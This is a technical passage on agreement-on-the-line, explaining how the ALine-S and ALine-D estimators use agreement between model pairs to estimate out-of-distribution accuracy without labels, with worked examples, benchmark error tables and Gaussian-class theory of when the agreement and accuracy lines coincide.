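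Agreement on the line doesn't fully answer Kirsch and Gal's objection that its key assumption can't be checked without labels. Without labels, one can check whether the agreement points form a line, but not whether that line has the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement points appear to form a perfect line, but it is still somewhat off from the accuracy line.

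On some shifts, the lines must be far apart. For example, Jiang and colleagues trained networks on PACS photos, and on cartoons these networks made errors about three times as often as they disagreed. Without a shift, disagreement usually roughly equals error. If that was true of these networks on new photos, coinciding lines would have made the two rates roughly equal on cartoons too.

### Question answering

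The results so far all concern image classifiers. Baek and colleagues also tried a task without a fixed list of labels, in which a model reads a passage and answers a question by marking a stretch of the text. Two answers can then partly overlap. The usual score for this task is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of marked words that are correct and the share of correct words that the model marked. If the correct answer is "stainless steel lid" and the model marks "steel lid", these shares are 1 and 2/3, so F1 is 0.8.

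F1 can compare two models as easily as it compares a model with the correct answer. Baek and colleagues treat one model's answers as correct and score the other against them, then do the reverse and average the two scores:

Agr_F1(h, h′) = ½ [F1(h, h′) + F1(h′, h)]

This needs no correct answers, and it relates to ordinary F1 as agreement relates to accuracy.

The shift they used comes from Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. The models were trained on SQuAD, a well-known reading test with questions about Wikipedia articles. Miller, Krauth and colleagues had crowdworkers write new questions by nearly the same procedure, but about other kinds of text, including Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then ran more than 100 models submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard on these questions. On the Amazon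 questions the models lost 17.4 F1 points on average, while the researchers, answering as a human baseline, lost only 3.0. The models' scores on the two tests followed a line with an R² of 0.89.

With 99 of the leaderboard models, Baek and colleagues found an R² of 0.94 for F1 agreement and 0.89 for F1. Both values are below the 0.95 that they require of a strong line, so the case falls between their categories. The result is valuable mainly because nobody had trained these models for the experiment. They came from many teams over several years, and they range from BiDAF, which predates transformer-based language models, to BERT and XLNet, two early transformers. However, R² measures only how closely the models follow each line, and the two lines could still differ in slope or intercept. Saxena and colleagues later compared the lines using GPT, OPT and Llama language models, also now old,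 that they had trained further on SQuAD. On the shifted questions, the F1 agreement line closely matched the F1 line in both slope and intercept.

### Other kinds of model

Miller and colleagues found that the accuracy line holds for neural networks and also for much older methods, including random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees), nearest neighbours (which give a photo the label of the most similar training photos) and linear models such as logistic regression. If the agreement line were just the accuracy line measured another way, the two lines should match for these methods too.

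Baek and colleagues tested whether the agreement and accuracy lines match on CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog. Besides neural networks, they used linear models, kernel support vector machines, nearest neighbours, random forests, AdaBoost (a weighted vote of simple classifiers) and random features models, which fit a linear classifier to randomly generated features of the image. They measured agreement only between models of the same family. The accuracies of all the families fell on one line. Several of the families also had a straight agreement line, but only the neural networks' line had the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line.

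Since all the families share one accuracy line, the difference must come from how much their mistakes overlap. A pair of random forests can match a pair of neural networks in accuracy both before and after the shift, but the two forests may make the same mistakes more or less often than the two networks do.

Someone with only random forests could plot the forests' agreement on foggy photos, find a straight line and use it to estimate accuracy. The estimates would be wrong, and they couldn't tell from the plot. The advice in 2022 was therefore to use neural networks.

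Results on two more shifts, CIFAR-10.2 and fMoW, were mostly similar. The neural networks' agreement slope was the closest to the accuracy slope, but on CIFAR-10.2 the random features models' agreement slope was also close. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) later proved that, under certain conditions, the disagreement and error lines of random features models that predict a number instead of a class have the same slope but can have different intercepts.

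Baek and colleagues concluded that there is something special about neural networks. However, their linear models worked directly on pixel values, so the comparison could not separate the effect of using a linear model from the effect of using raw pixels as input. Later work found linear models that do show the match. Saxena and colleagues found it in linear models that used image features from CLIP. In *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) showed it on simulated data with normally distributed classes.

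## From the agreement line to an accuracy estimate: the ALine algorithms

Baek and colleagues used the match between the agreement and accuracy lines to build two estimators of OOD accuracy, ALine-S and ALine-D. Both fit a line to the agreement of model pairs and treat it as the accuracy line. To estimate a model's OOD accuracy, ALine-S uses only this line and the model's ID accuracy. ALine-D also uses how often that model agrees with the others on the shifted data.

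### From predictions to a fitted line

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run every network on the labelled ID validation set and the unlabelled OOD inputs, and store the labels it predicts.
2. Compare the predictions on the validation set with the correct labels to get each network's ID accuracy.
3. For every pair of networks, count how often the two give the same label on the ID data, and do the same on the OOD data.
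4. Convert all accuracies and agreements to the probit scale.
5. Fit a straight line to the pairs, with ID agreement on the horizontal axis and OOD agreement on the vertical.
6. Check R² to see how closely the pairs follow the line.
7. If the fit is good, estimate each network's OOD accuracy with ALine-S or ALine-D.

A few symbols make the rest easier to follow. All of them stand for probit values, with u for ID data and v for OOD data. Small letters belong to single models, so u_i is the ID accuracy of model i and v_i its unknown OOD accuracy. Capitals belong to pairs, so U_ij and V_ij are the ID and OOD agreement of models i and j. Step 5 then finds the slope â and intercept b̂ that minimise

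Σ (V_ij − a × U_ij − b)²

where the sum runs over all pairs. A collection of n models has n(n − 1)/2 of them, and the estimators use every one, although Baek and colleagues' plots show only one random pair per model. A pair that agrees on 100% of a sample has no finite probit value. Two nearly identical networks can reach 100% on a small sample, and the user then has to leave that pair out.

No theorem determines how high R² must be in step 6. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues used Baek and colleagues' cutoff of 0.95 as a working rule. They compared estimators separately on the shifts where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less. If the line passes the check, the user also has reason to choose the network with the highest ID accuracy.

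### ALine-S

ALine-S (the S is for "simple") puts the fitted slope and intercept into the equation of the accuracy line:

v_i ≈ â × u_i + b̂

Applying Φ to the result converts it back to a percentage. A model's own behaviour on the shifted data has little effect on its estimate, because it enters only through the line, which is fitted to all the models together. Two models with the same ID accuracy always get the same estimate, and if the line slopes upward, the estimates rank the models exactly as their ID accuracies do.

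### ALine-D

ALine-D starts from the accuracy line for two models i and j. Averaging the two equations gives

(v_i + v_j)/2 = a × (u_i + u_j)/2 + b

If the agreement line has the same slope and intercept, the pair's own agreements supply a value for the intercept:

b = V_ij − a × U_ij

Putting this into the first equation eliminates b:

(v_i + v_j)/2 = V_ij + a × [(u_i + u_j)/2 − U_ij]

This is the relation G_OOD = a × G_ID rearranged. The user can measure everything on the right except a, which is replaced by the fitted â. The right-hand side is the pair's OOD agreement plus an adjustment for how far its agreement on familiar data falls below its average accuracy on that data. Baek and colleagues compared the two sides for every pair among their 467 CIFAR-10 networks and found a close match throughout, even for pairs of poor networks.

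Each pair of models gives one equation, and each model adds one unknown. Two models give a single equation, which fixes their average but doesn't determine which is better. At least three models are needed for a unique solution, since three models give three equations for three unknowns. A larger collection has more equations than unknowns (108,811 against 467 for the CIFAR-10 networks), and no set of accuracies will satisfy all of them exactly. ALine-D therefore finds the values of v_i that minimize the sum of squared differences between the two sides of each equation, and converts them back to percentages.

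### A worked example

Three hypothetical models, A, B and C, have ID accuracies of 95%, 90% and 84%, with probit values of 1.645, 1.282 and 0.994. The table lists the agreements of the three pairs, with probit values in brackets.

| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement | Average ID accuracy (probit) | Right-hand side of the ALine-D equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 91% (1.341) | 82.6% (0.938) | 1.463 | 1.055 |
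| A and C | 85% (1.036) | 75.2% (0.681) | 1.320 | 0.950 |
| B and C | 82% (0.915) | 70.0% (0.524) | 1.138 | 0.736 |

A least-squares line through the three agreement points has a slope of 0.949 and an intercept of −0.327, with an R² of 0.989. For model A, ALine-S gives 0.949 × 1.645 − 0.327 = 1.234, and Φ(1.234) is 89.1%.

For ALine-D, the last column comes from the pair equation. For B and C, it is 0.524 + 0.949 × (1.138 − 0.915) = 0.736. Adding the values for the two pairs that include A and subtracting the value for the pair that doesn't leaves v_A:

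v_A = 1.055 + 0.950 − 0.736 = 1.269

Φ(1.269) is 89.8%. The same steps for B and C give 0.841 and 0.631.

| Model | ID accuracy | ALine-S estimate | ALine-D estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| B | 90% | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| C | 84% | 73.1% | 73.6% |

The estimates for B differ most because B is in both of the pairs that agree less often than the fitted line predicts. The predicted agreement on the shifted inputs is 82.8% for A and B and 70.6% for B and C, and both measured rates are a little lower. A and C agree more often than predicted (75.2% against 74.4%). ALine-D therefore lowers its estimate for B and raises its estimates for A and C.

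These differences are all under one percentage point. With 2,000 unlabelled inputs, an agreement rate near 75% has a standard error of about one point, so a real user could not rule out that B's lower estimate is due to chance.

### What ALine-D corrects, and what it can't

The same reasoning works for a collection of any size. Let r_ij be the vertical distance of a pair's point from the fitted line, positive if the pair agrees more than the line predicts. The right-hand side of the pair equation is then the average of the two ALine-S estimates plus r_ij. So ALine-D is ALine-S with a correction c_i for each model. If the line was fitted to the same pairs, the least-squares solution is

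c_i = 2/(n − 2) × (sum of r_ij over all pairs that include model i)

In a large collection of models, the correction is about twice the average distance of a model's pairs from the line. With only three models, it is four times that distance, so random errors in the measured agreements have a larger effect.

The distances of the points from a least-squares line add up to zero, and so do the corrections. ALine-D therefore changes the estimates for individual models, but its average estimate across the collection is the same as ALine-S's on the probit scale. If the agreement line is too high, both methods' estimates are too high on average by the same amount. Although the derivation eliminates the intercept, ALine-D still depends on the two intercepts being equal. The intercepts can differ even where the slopes match, as in the random features models of Lee and colleagues.

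The derivation doesn't show that ALine-D is the better estimator either, because it assumes that both lines hold exactly, in which case every r_ij is zero and the two methods give identical answers. ALine-D is better only if models that agree with the others less than expected are also less accurate than expected. This is plausible because a network that makes extra mistakes on shifted data will often make them on inputs that other networks get right. But a network could also agree less because its mistakes are unusual, even if it makes no more of them than expected, and ALine-D would then underestimate its accuracy.

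### Errors in the 2022 tests

Baek and colleagues tested both estimators on eight shifts with a strong line. They reported fitted lines for six of these. The other two are the CIFAR-10C saturation corruption and RxRx1, for which they trained 36 networks themselves. The table gives the mean absolute error over all models in each collection. Its last column shows how much higher the agreement line is than the accuracy line for a model with 80% ID accuracy.

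| Shifted test set | ALine-S error (points) | ALine-D error (points) | Gap between the lines at 80% ID accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10C fog | 1.75 | 1.45 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10C snow | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10C saturation | 0.77 | 0.41 | Not reported |
| fMoW | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.4 |
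| RxRx1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | Not reported |

The paper summarizes these results as an error of at most 2% where agreement is on the line. ALine-D's error is within that limit on six of the eight shifts and just above it on ImageNetV2, but almost twice that limit on CIFAR-10.2. The average error over the eight shifts is about 1.5 points for ALine-D and 1.7 for ALine-S.

On CIFAR-10.2, the differences in slope and intercept put the agreement line too high by about 3 points for a model with 60% ID accuracy, 4.5 points at 90% and 4 points at 95%. These gaps are enough to explain the average error of 3.93 points. ALine-D can't remove an error that all the models share, and its error matches that of ALine-S to two decimal places.

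On ImageNetV2 and fMoW, too, the error of ALine-S is close to the gap between the lines, and ALine-D improves on it by very little. ALine-D helps more on fog and snow, where the errors of ALine-S are clearly larger than the gap. Part of that error must come from individual models that lie off the line, which ALine-D is meant to correct for. In points, ALine-D improves most on snow, which also has the lowest R² of the six shifts with reported lines.

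These errors can be compared with the error from labelling a random sample of the shifted data. If a model's true OOD accuracy is 80%, an estimate from about 830 labelled inputs would be off by 1.11 points on average, which matches ALine-D's error on CIFAR-10.1. Matching its average error of 3.93 points on CIFAR-10.2 would take only 66 labelled inputs. ALine-D therefore saves a good deal of labelling on CIFAR-10.1 but little on CIFAR-10.2. Without labels, a user can't tell which of these situations applies.

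The errors are also averages over a whole collection of models, and the estimate for a single model can be further off. However, Baek and colleagues found that ALine-D, unlike its closest rival, worked about equally well for weak and strong networks.

The method also applies to question answering. ALine-D's average error was 2.8 F1 points for the 99 SQuAD models on questions about Amazon reviews.

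### Later comparisons of the two versions

ALine-D was at least as good as ALine-S on all eight shifts in 2022, but later results are mixed. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied both to networks that adjust themselves to unlabelled shifted data while in use. ALine-D had the lower error in 15 of the 18 combinations of benchmark and adaptation method in their main results. For networks adapted with TENT, a widely used method, the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 photos was 0.88 points with ALine-D and 1.64 with ALine-S.

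Saxena and colleagues found the opposite for models that start from large pretrained networks. ALine-S had lower error than ALine-D on 12 of their 16 benchmark entries. The difference was largest on fMoW, where the MAPE was 7.3% for ALine-S and 14.3% for ALine-D.

The mix of models in each collection may explain this. Kim and colleagues mostly compared networks with different architectures, whereas the image models in the 2024 tests were all linear classifiers on the same frozen CLIP features. How often two such classifiers agree may depend more on their similarity than on their accuracy, in which case the corrections would add noise. Consistent with this, ALine-D did better on three of the four question-answering shifts, where the collection combined several pretrained language models. But ALine-S did better on both text classification shifts, where the collection also included several language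 models, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

ALine-D needs no measurements beyond those for ALine-S, so a user can easily compute both. If the two estimates for a model are far apart, its agreements with other models don't fit the line well, and neither estimate is very trustworthy.

### How many models, and which

Three models are enough to solve the equations, but they give only three points for fitting the line, which makes R² almost useless as a check. Three random points whose horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent and normally distributed have an R² of at least 0.95 about one time in seven.

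Baek and colleagues measured how ALine-D's error changes with the number of networks used. They drew random sets of 3 to 463 networks from the CIFAR-10 collection and 3 to 48 from the ImageNet collection, and averaged three draws for each size. On CIFAR-10.1, the error dropped very quickly as the sets grew beyond three networks. On ImageNetV2, it was about 2.5 points with three networks and declined slightly as the sets grew. On the fog corruption, it was below 1.8 points even with three networks, and adding more did not reduce it.

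They conclude that fewer than 15 models can be enough if agreement is on the line. It makes sense that more models help so little, because they make the agreement line more precise but don't move it closer to the accuracy line. With 48 models instead of 13, the estimate for ImageNetV2 would still be about 2 points too high. However, three draws per size are too few to show how often a small collection gives a bad estimate, and the wide intervals for the slope difference in sets of ten models suggest that this happens.

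The models also need to differ in ID accuracy. If they all score about 90%, their agreements may lie close together on the horizontal axis, and small measurement errors can then greatly change the line's slope. Saxena and colleagues trained their models for different lengths of time to get a spread of accuracies.

A collection of mixed architectures seems the better default, but three comparisons aren't enough to settle whether the architectures should differ. Baek and colleagues compared sets of 20 PreActResNet18 networks with sets of 20 networks of mixed architectures, averaging the results over ten draws of each. The mixed sets gave better estimates on CIFAR-10.1 and on fog. On fMoW, they compared sets of ten DenseNet121 networks with mixed sets of ten, and the single architecture did better. The fMoW result is weak evidence because the collection has only 11 DenseNet121 networks, so all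 ten draws were nearly the same set.

### One model of interest

Many users care about only one network. A hospital that has bought a chest X-ray classifier, for example, can still apply ALine if it finds other networks trained for the same task to compare with its own.

In one experiment, Baek and colleagues trained a single ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and used 29 existing pretrained networks as its companions. They then used ALine-D to estimate its accuracy on each CIFAR-10C corruption at each strength. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the true accuracies and an R² of 0.974. So ALine-D very reliably ranks corruptions by how much they hurt a given network, at least on this benchmark. Correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, though, so estimates that were all 5 points too high would score just as well.

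If the user has no companion models, they can save checkpoints during training and use them as the collection. Baek and colleagues tried this with their ResNet18 checkpoints from CIFAR-10 and with ResNet50 checkpoints from ImageNet, saved after every epoch. The ImageNet checkpoints gave a good linear fit too.

| Shifted test set | ALine-D error with independently trained networks (points) | ALine-D error with checkpoints of one run (points) |
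|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 2.19 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 3.61 |

The errors of the checkpoint estimates are nearly twice as large, although the paper calls these estimates slightly worse. The errors are still small enough to reveal a serious drop in accuracy, and the collection requires one training run instead of hundreds. The averages include early checkpoints that nobody would use, so the error for the finished network could be smaller or larger. The approach also requires saved checkpoints, and a hospital that buys a finished classifier will usually receive only the last one.

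Test-time adaptation can also produce many models from one. Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and number of adaptation steps, and also started from ten checkpoints saved between epochs 100 and 190 of a 200-epoch run. On the shifts they tested, the resulting models mostly fell on a common line, with an R² close to 1 for both accuracy and agreement. But on corrupted ImageNet photos, models adapted with very small learning rates deviated from the line.

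When the models are lightly fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network, some ways of making the copies differ give an agreement line that doesn't match the accuracy line.

### Cost

Nearly all the computing time goes into running the networks. Each network processes every ID and OOD input once. For CIFAR-10, the inputs are the 10,000 original test photos and the 2,000 in CIFAR-10.1, so the full collection of 467 networks makes about 5.6 million predictions. Checking the stored labels of all 108,811 pairs for agreement then takes about 1.3 billion comparisons, but each takes far less time than running a network. With ten networks, the totals are 120,000 predictions and 45 pairs. Methods that rely on a single model's confidence need even less computing because they run only that model.

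The formulas use only the predicted labels, so a user doesn't need access to a network's weights or confidence scores and can include models that other groups have trained. The user can also reuse the ID predictions. When data arrive from a third hospital, the user runs the networks only on the new scans, recomputes the OOD agreements and fits a new line.

Test-time adaptation requires more computation for the ID part, because the network changes with every batch of shifted data and has to process ID data after each change. Kim and colleagues so tested how much ID data the estimate needs, drawing ten random subsets at each size from 50% down to 1%. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photos, 5% of the ID data gave errors close to those with 50%.

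## Why the two lines can coincide

ALine uses the slope and intercept of the agreement line for the accuracy line, but its formulas don't explain why the two lines should match. In a simple setting with two classes and normally distributed inputs, one can calculate accuracy and agreement exactly. The accuracy line then follows in a few steps, but the agreement line needs an extra condition.

### The accuracy line for two Gaussian classes

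Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs x of each class are scattered normally around the class mean:

x given y ~ N(y × μ, σ²Σ)

The two class means are μ and −μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes the shape of the scatter, and σ its overall size. A linear classifier with weights w computes the score w·x and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

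Among inputs with label +1, the score is normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ√(wᵀΣw). The classifier is right when the score is positive, and by symmetry it does equally well on the other class, so

Acc(w) = Φ(u), with u = w·μ / (σ√(wᵀΣw))

The probit accuracy u is therefore the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations of the score.

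A scale shift multiplies the class means by a constant α and the spread σ by a constant γ. In the formula for u, this multiplies the numerator by α and the denominator by γ, so the OOD probit accuracy is

v = m × u, with m = α/γ

Because m is the same for every w, every linear classifier lies exactly on a line with slope m and intercept zero, however it was trained. With m = 0.6, for example, a 90% accuracy becomes 77.9%, and a 97.7% accuracy becomes 88.5%.

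Miller and colleagues proved a more general version for classes that scatter equally in all directions (Σ = I). The class means may also move by a distance β in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given w, so the move hardly changes the score. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line on the probit scale is at most

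(β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

where d is the number of dimensions. For β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.14 in 100 dimensions and 0.004 in 100,000. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, linear classifiers followed the predicted line, and so did nearest neighbours, a nonlinear method that the theorem does not cover.

The direction of the shift must be independent of the classifier. Pretraining data that contain information about the shift can break this condition and put a model above the line. An adversary who knows the classifiers can also choose a direction for which they no longer fall on a line.

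A change in the shape of the scatter also breaks the line. Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses only A is right 84% of the time, and so is one that uses only B. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features, the classifier that uses A is still right 81% of the time, but the one that uses B drops to 58%, because the noise is five times B's standard deviation. Noise in proportion to each feature's spread (0.5 for A and 0.05 for B) would leave both at 81%. This is why noise with the same covariance as the images gave a much tighter line on CIFAR-10 than ordinary Gaussian noise did.

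*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to other models and tasks, including regression and signal estimation. It attributes the regular relation between ID and OOD error to high dimension, because in large systems both errors come to depend on a single parameter.

### An account based on similar models

Another explanation does not assume that the inputs are normally distributed. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start from the observation that image classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same inputs. Their central quantity is the dominance probability, the chance that the less accurate of two models is right on an input that the more accurate one gets wrong. If it is zero for every pair, each model is right on every input that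 a less accurate model gets right, and on some others.

If three ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the second gets right one group of inputs that the first gets wrong, and the third gets right another group that the second gets wrong. Each group is 10% of all inputs. If the shift makes both groups more or less common by about the same factor, the gaps between the three accuracies stay about equal and the models stay on a line. Inputs that all three models get right or all three get wrong don't affect this, because they change the three accuracies equally.

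Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. The dominance probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the frequency of the relevant groups of inputs fell by at most 31% and rose by at most 38%, apart from a small constant. For three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and dominance probabilities of up to 5%, a shift of this size can put the middle model at most 8.4 points off the line through the other two. If the models made their mistakes independently, the middle model could be 16.3 points off.

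These conditions are sufficient for an approximate line but may not be necessary. On CIFAR-10.1, the frequencies of rare groups changed so much that the bound is weak, yet the observed line is nearly perfect. Mania and Sra also don't explain why models are so similar, and their account gives no particular reason to use the probit scale. For the ImageNet models, a two-piece linear fit to the untransformed accuracies was almost as good as a single line on the probit scale (R² of 0.997 against 0.998).

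Similarity between models supports the accuracy line, but it can also make that line differ from the agreement line, because models that make the same mistakes keep agreeing while their accuracy falls.

### Agreement depends on one more number

In their 2025 theory paper, Baek and colleagues worked out how similar two linear classifiers can be for the lines to match. They returned to the two Gaussian classes and defined a similarity score for a pair of classifiers:

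ρ = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) × √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

This is the correlation between the two classifiers' scores within a class. It is 1 if the classifiers are identical and 0 if their scores are independent within each class.

If the two classifiers have probit accuracies u₁ and u₂, their agreement is

Agr(u₁, u₂, ρ) = Φ₂(u₁, u₂; ρ) + Φ₂(−u₁, −u₂; ρ)

where Φ₂(a, b; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b respectively. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second the chance that both are wrong.

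A scale shift multiplies u₁ and u₂ by m but leaves ρ unchanged, so the pair lies on the accuracy line only if

Φ⁻¹(Agr(m × u₁, m × u₂, ρ)) = m × Φ⁻¹(Agr(u₁, u₂, ρ))

For accuracy, the probit function cancelled Φ and left a linear formula. It does not cancel a sum of two Φ₂ terms, so this equation holds only for certain values of ρ.

The table is for two classifiers with 90% ID accuracy and m = 0.6. Both drop to 77.9% accuracy on the shifted data, however similar they are. The last column shows the result of applying the accuracy line to their ID agreement.

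| Similarity score ρ | ID agreement | OOD agreement | OOD agreement predicted by the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.6% | 70.9% |
| 0.41 | 85.4% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| 0.9 | 93.8% | 89.4% | 82.2% |

If the classifiers make their mistakes independently (ρ = 0), their agreement falls 5 points further than the line predicts. At ρ = 0.9 they share most of their new mistakes, and their agreement is 7 points above the prediction. At ρ = 0.41 the prediction is almost exact.

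Classifiers at chance level show the problem most clearly. Both probit accuracies are then zero, multiplying them by m changes nothing, and the agreement formula reduces to

Agr = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

on ID and OOD data alike. Two such classifiers with ρ = 0.5 agree on 66.7% of inputs before and after the shift, whereas the line with m = 0.6 predicts a drop to 60.2%. Similar weak models therefore sit on the diagonal of the plot, above the accuracy line. Only unrelated ones, which agree half the time, are on it.

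### A collection in which the lines match

A whole collection of models has a matching agreement line only if ρ is near the right value for most pairs, weak and strong. Baek and colleagues constructed one in which this happens. Each classifier is a mixture of the best possible linear classifier w* and a random direction ε perpendicular to it, both scaled to length one:

w = t × w* + √(1 − t²) × ε

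At t = 0 the classifier guesses at random, and at t = 1 it is optimal. In between, it resembles a classifier that has trained for a while from random weights. The paper calls this a convex collection.

When Σ = I, the random part adds nothing to w·μ, so a classifier's probit accuracy is t × ‖μ‖/σ, where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. The similarity score of two classifiers is

ρ = t₁t₂ + √(1 − t₁²) × √(1 − t₂²) × (ε₁·ε₂)

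Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so ε₁·ε₂ is close to zero. What remains is t₁t₂, or

ρ ≈ u₁u₂ / (‖μ‖/σ)²

In the paper's experiments ‖μ‖/σ is 2, so the best classifier is 97.7% accurate. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy then have an expected ρ of 1.28²/4 = 0.41, the value in the table at which the prediction is almost exact. With 500 dimensions, ρ is within about 0.07 of this value with probability at least 95%. Two classifiers at chance level have an expected ρ of zero, so they are on the line too.

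To see how far ρ can stray, Baek and colleagues searched a fine grid of accuracies and similarity scores for pairs within 0.05 of the line on the probit scale. They covered ID accuracies from 50% to 97.7% and values of m from 0.2 to 0.9, and summarized the result with a fitted formula:

ρ = 0.3 × u₁u₂ × (√m − 0.2) ± [0.1m − 0.1m²(1 − u₁)(1 − u₂) + 0.5m³]

The centre of this range is proportional to u₁u₂, as is the expected similarity in the convex collection, so the match can hold simultaneously for pairs of very different quality. The formula is only a rough fit. For two 90% classifiers and m = 0.6, it gives a range of 0.12 to 0.45, while solving the agreement equation directly gives roughly 0.28 to 0.52. Both ranges include the expected value of 0.41.

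The acceptable range narrows and moves towards zero as the shift grows. At m = 0.2, two classifiers with 90% ID accuracy drop to 60% accuracy. If their ρ is 0.41, their agreement drops only to 64.8%, rather than to the predicted 58.4%. The convex collection had a matching line at m = 0.4 and above, but not at m = 0.2.

The task must also be learnable to a high accuracy. If the best possible classifier were right only 92% of the time, two classifiers with 90% accuracy would both have to be close to it, and the expected ρ would be 0.83. At m = 0.6, they would agree on 86.2% of the shifted data instead of the predicted 80.0%. Baek and colleagues note that this fits the 2022 benchmarks, where the lines matched if the best model's ID accuracy was at least 90%, as on CIFAR-10, or if the shift was small, as on fMoW.

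The calculation applies to mixtures of w* and a random direction. Real training is noisy and generally doesn't follow a straight path from the random start to the optimum. But when Baek and colleagues trained logistic classifiers by gradient descent from random starting weights, pairs of them had about the same similarity scores as pairs from the convex collection. In both cases, the two classifiers aren't too similar because each retains part of a different random start. Models that all start from one pretrained network may lack this source of difference.

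### Covariance that decays quickly

Two random directions are nearly perpendicular only if the data vary in many dimensions. The eigenvalues of Σ measure how much the data vary along each of its main directions, and they are all equal when Σ = I. Baek and colleagues also tried a covariance in which the second eigenvalue is a quarter of the first, the third a ninth, and so on. With 500 dimensions, the first direction then accounts for 61% of the variance.

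The scores of two random classifiers now depend heavily on their weights on a few directions. The scores are strongly correlated if these weights have the same sign and strongly anticorrelated if they have opposite signs, so the similarity scores vary widely from pair to pair, and many fall outside the range in which the lines match. The accuracy line stays perfect because a scale shift multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by m, whatever the shape of Σ. A user would see scattered agreement points and might wrongly conclude that there is no accuracy line.

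Something similar happens with real image features. Baek and colleagues trained linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 on the frozen features of an openly available version of CLIP and tested them on all 19 CIFAR-10C corruptions. Both relations were strong for most corruptions. The table lists the six corruptions with the largest difference in R² between accuracy and agreement, and the three with the smallest.

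| Corruption | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Speckle noise | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Impulse noise | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Fog | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Contrast | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For each corruption, the researchers computed the covariance of the features within each class, averaged it over the classes and examined the eigenvalues of the result. The eigenvalues decayed faster for the corruptions with weak agreement lines. The corruptions with the weakest agreement lines also had the largest shifts, as measured by the slope of the accuracy line.

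Both patterns fit the theory, but because they occur together, the experiment can't show which weakens agreement. The corruptions are also not pure scale shifts. Gaussian noise, for example, changes the shape of the scatter, which can change ρ, and the theory of scale shifts assumes that ρ stays fixed. Users also can't readily use the eigenvalues as a warning sign, because computing a covariance within each class requires labels for the shifted data.

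### When there is no accuracy line

When the agreement points are scattered, the user can't estimate accuracy from them, even if an accuracy line exists. A clean agreement line without an accuracy line is worse, because it leads the user to trust a wrong estimate. Baek and colleagues proved a bound that partly rules out this second case.

Under a general shift, a model's OOD probit accuracy is m × u + δ, where m is now the slope of the accuracy line through the chance-level point and the optimal classifier, and δ is the model's distance from that line. A pair's distance from the same line has three parts: the mismatch that would exist under a pure scale shift, as in the table for the two 90% classifiers; a part from the two models' δ values; and a part from any change in ρ. The theorem concerns the part from δ.

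Suppose the model farthest from the accuracy line lies below it, at a distance |δ_bad|, and has an ID probit accuracy of u_bad. Let u* be the ID probit accuracy of the optimal classifier, which must also be in the collection. Then for at least one pair, the part that comes from δ is no smaller than

[2Φ(m × √(u*² − u_bad²)) − 1] × |δ_bad|

The proof pairs the bad model with the optimal classifier. If that classifier were always right, the bad model's agreement with it would equal the bad model's accuracy, and the whole deviation would carry over. The bracket gives how much carries over when the classifier is good but not perfect. With u* = 2, a bad model at 90% ID accuracy and m = 0.6, the bracket is 0.64. A model 0.5 below the accuracy line would then contribute at least 0.32 to the distance of its agreement with the optimal classifier from the line.

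The theorem does not guarantee that agreement on the line occurs only with accuracy on the line, although Baek and colleagues present it that way. It bounds only one part of the distance, and the other two parts can have the opposite sign and cancel it. It does not cover a collection whose worst model lies above the accuracy line. It also guarantees only one pair with a large deviation, which would barely lower R² among thousands of pairs.

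### Random features regression

Lee and colleagues had already found that disagreement can follow a clean line when error does not follow a clear one. They studied a random features model, which is closer to a neural network in one respect and further from it in others. Its first layer keeps its random weights, and training adjusts only the second. The model predicts a number, so its error is the mean squared difference between prediction and truth, and the disagreement of two models is the mean squared difference between their predictions.

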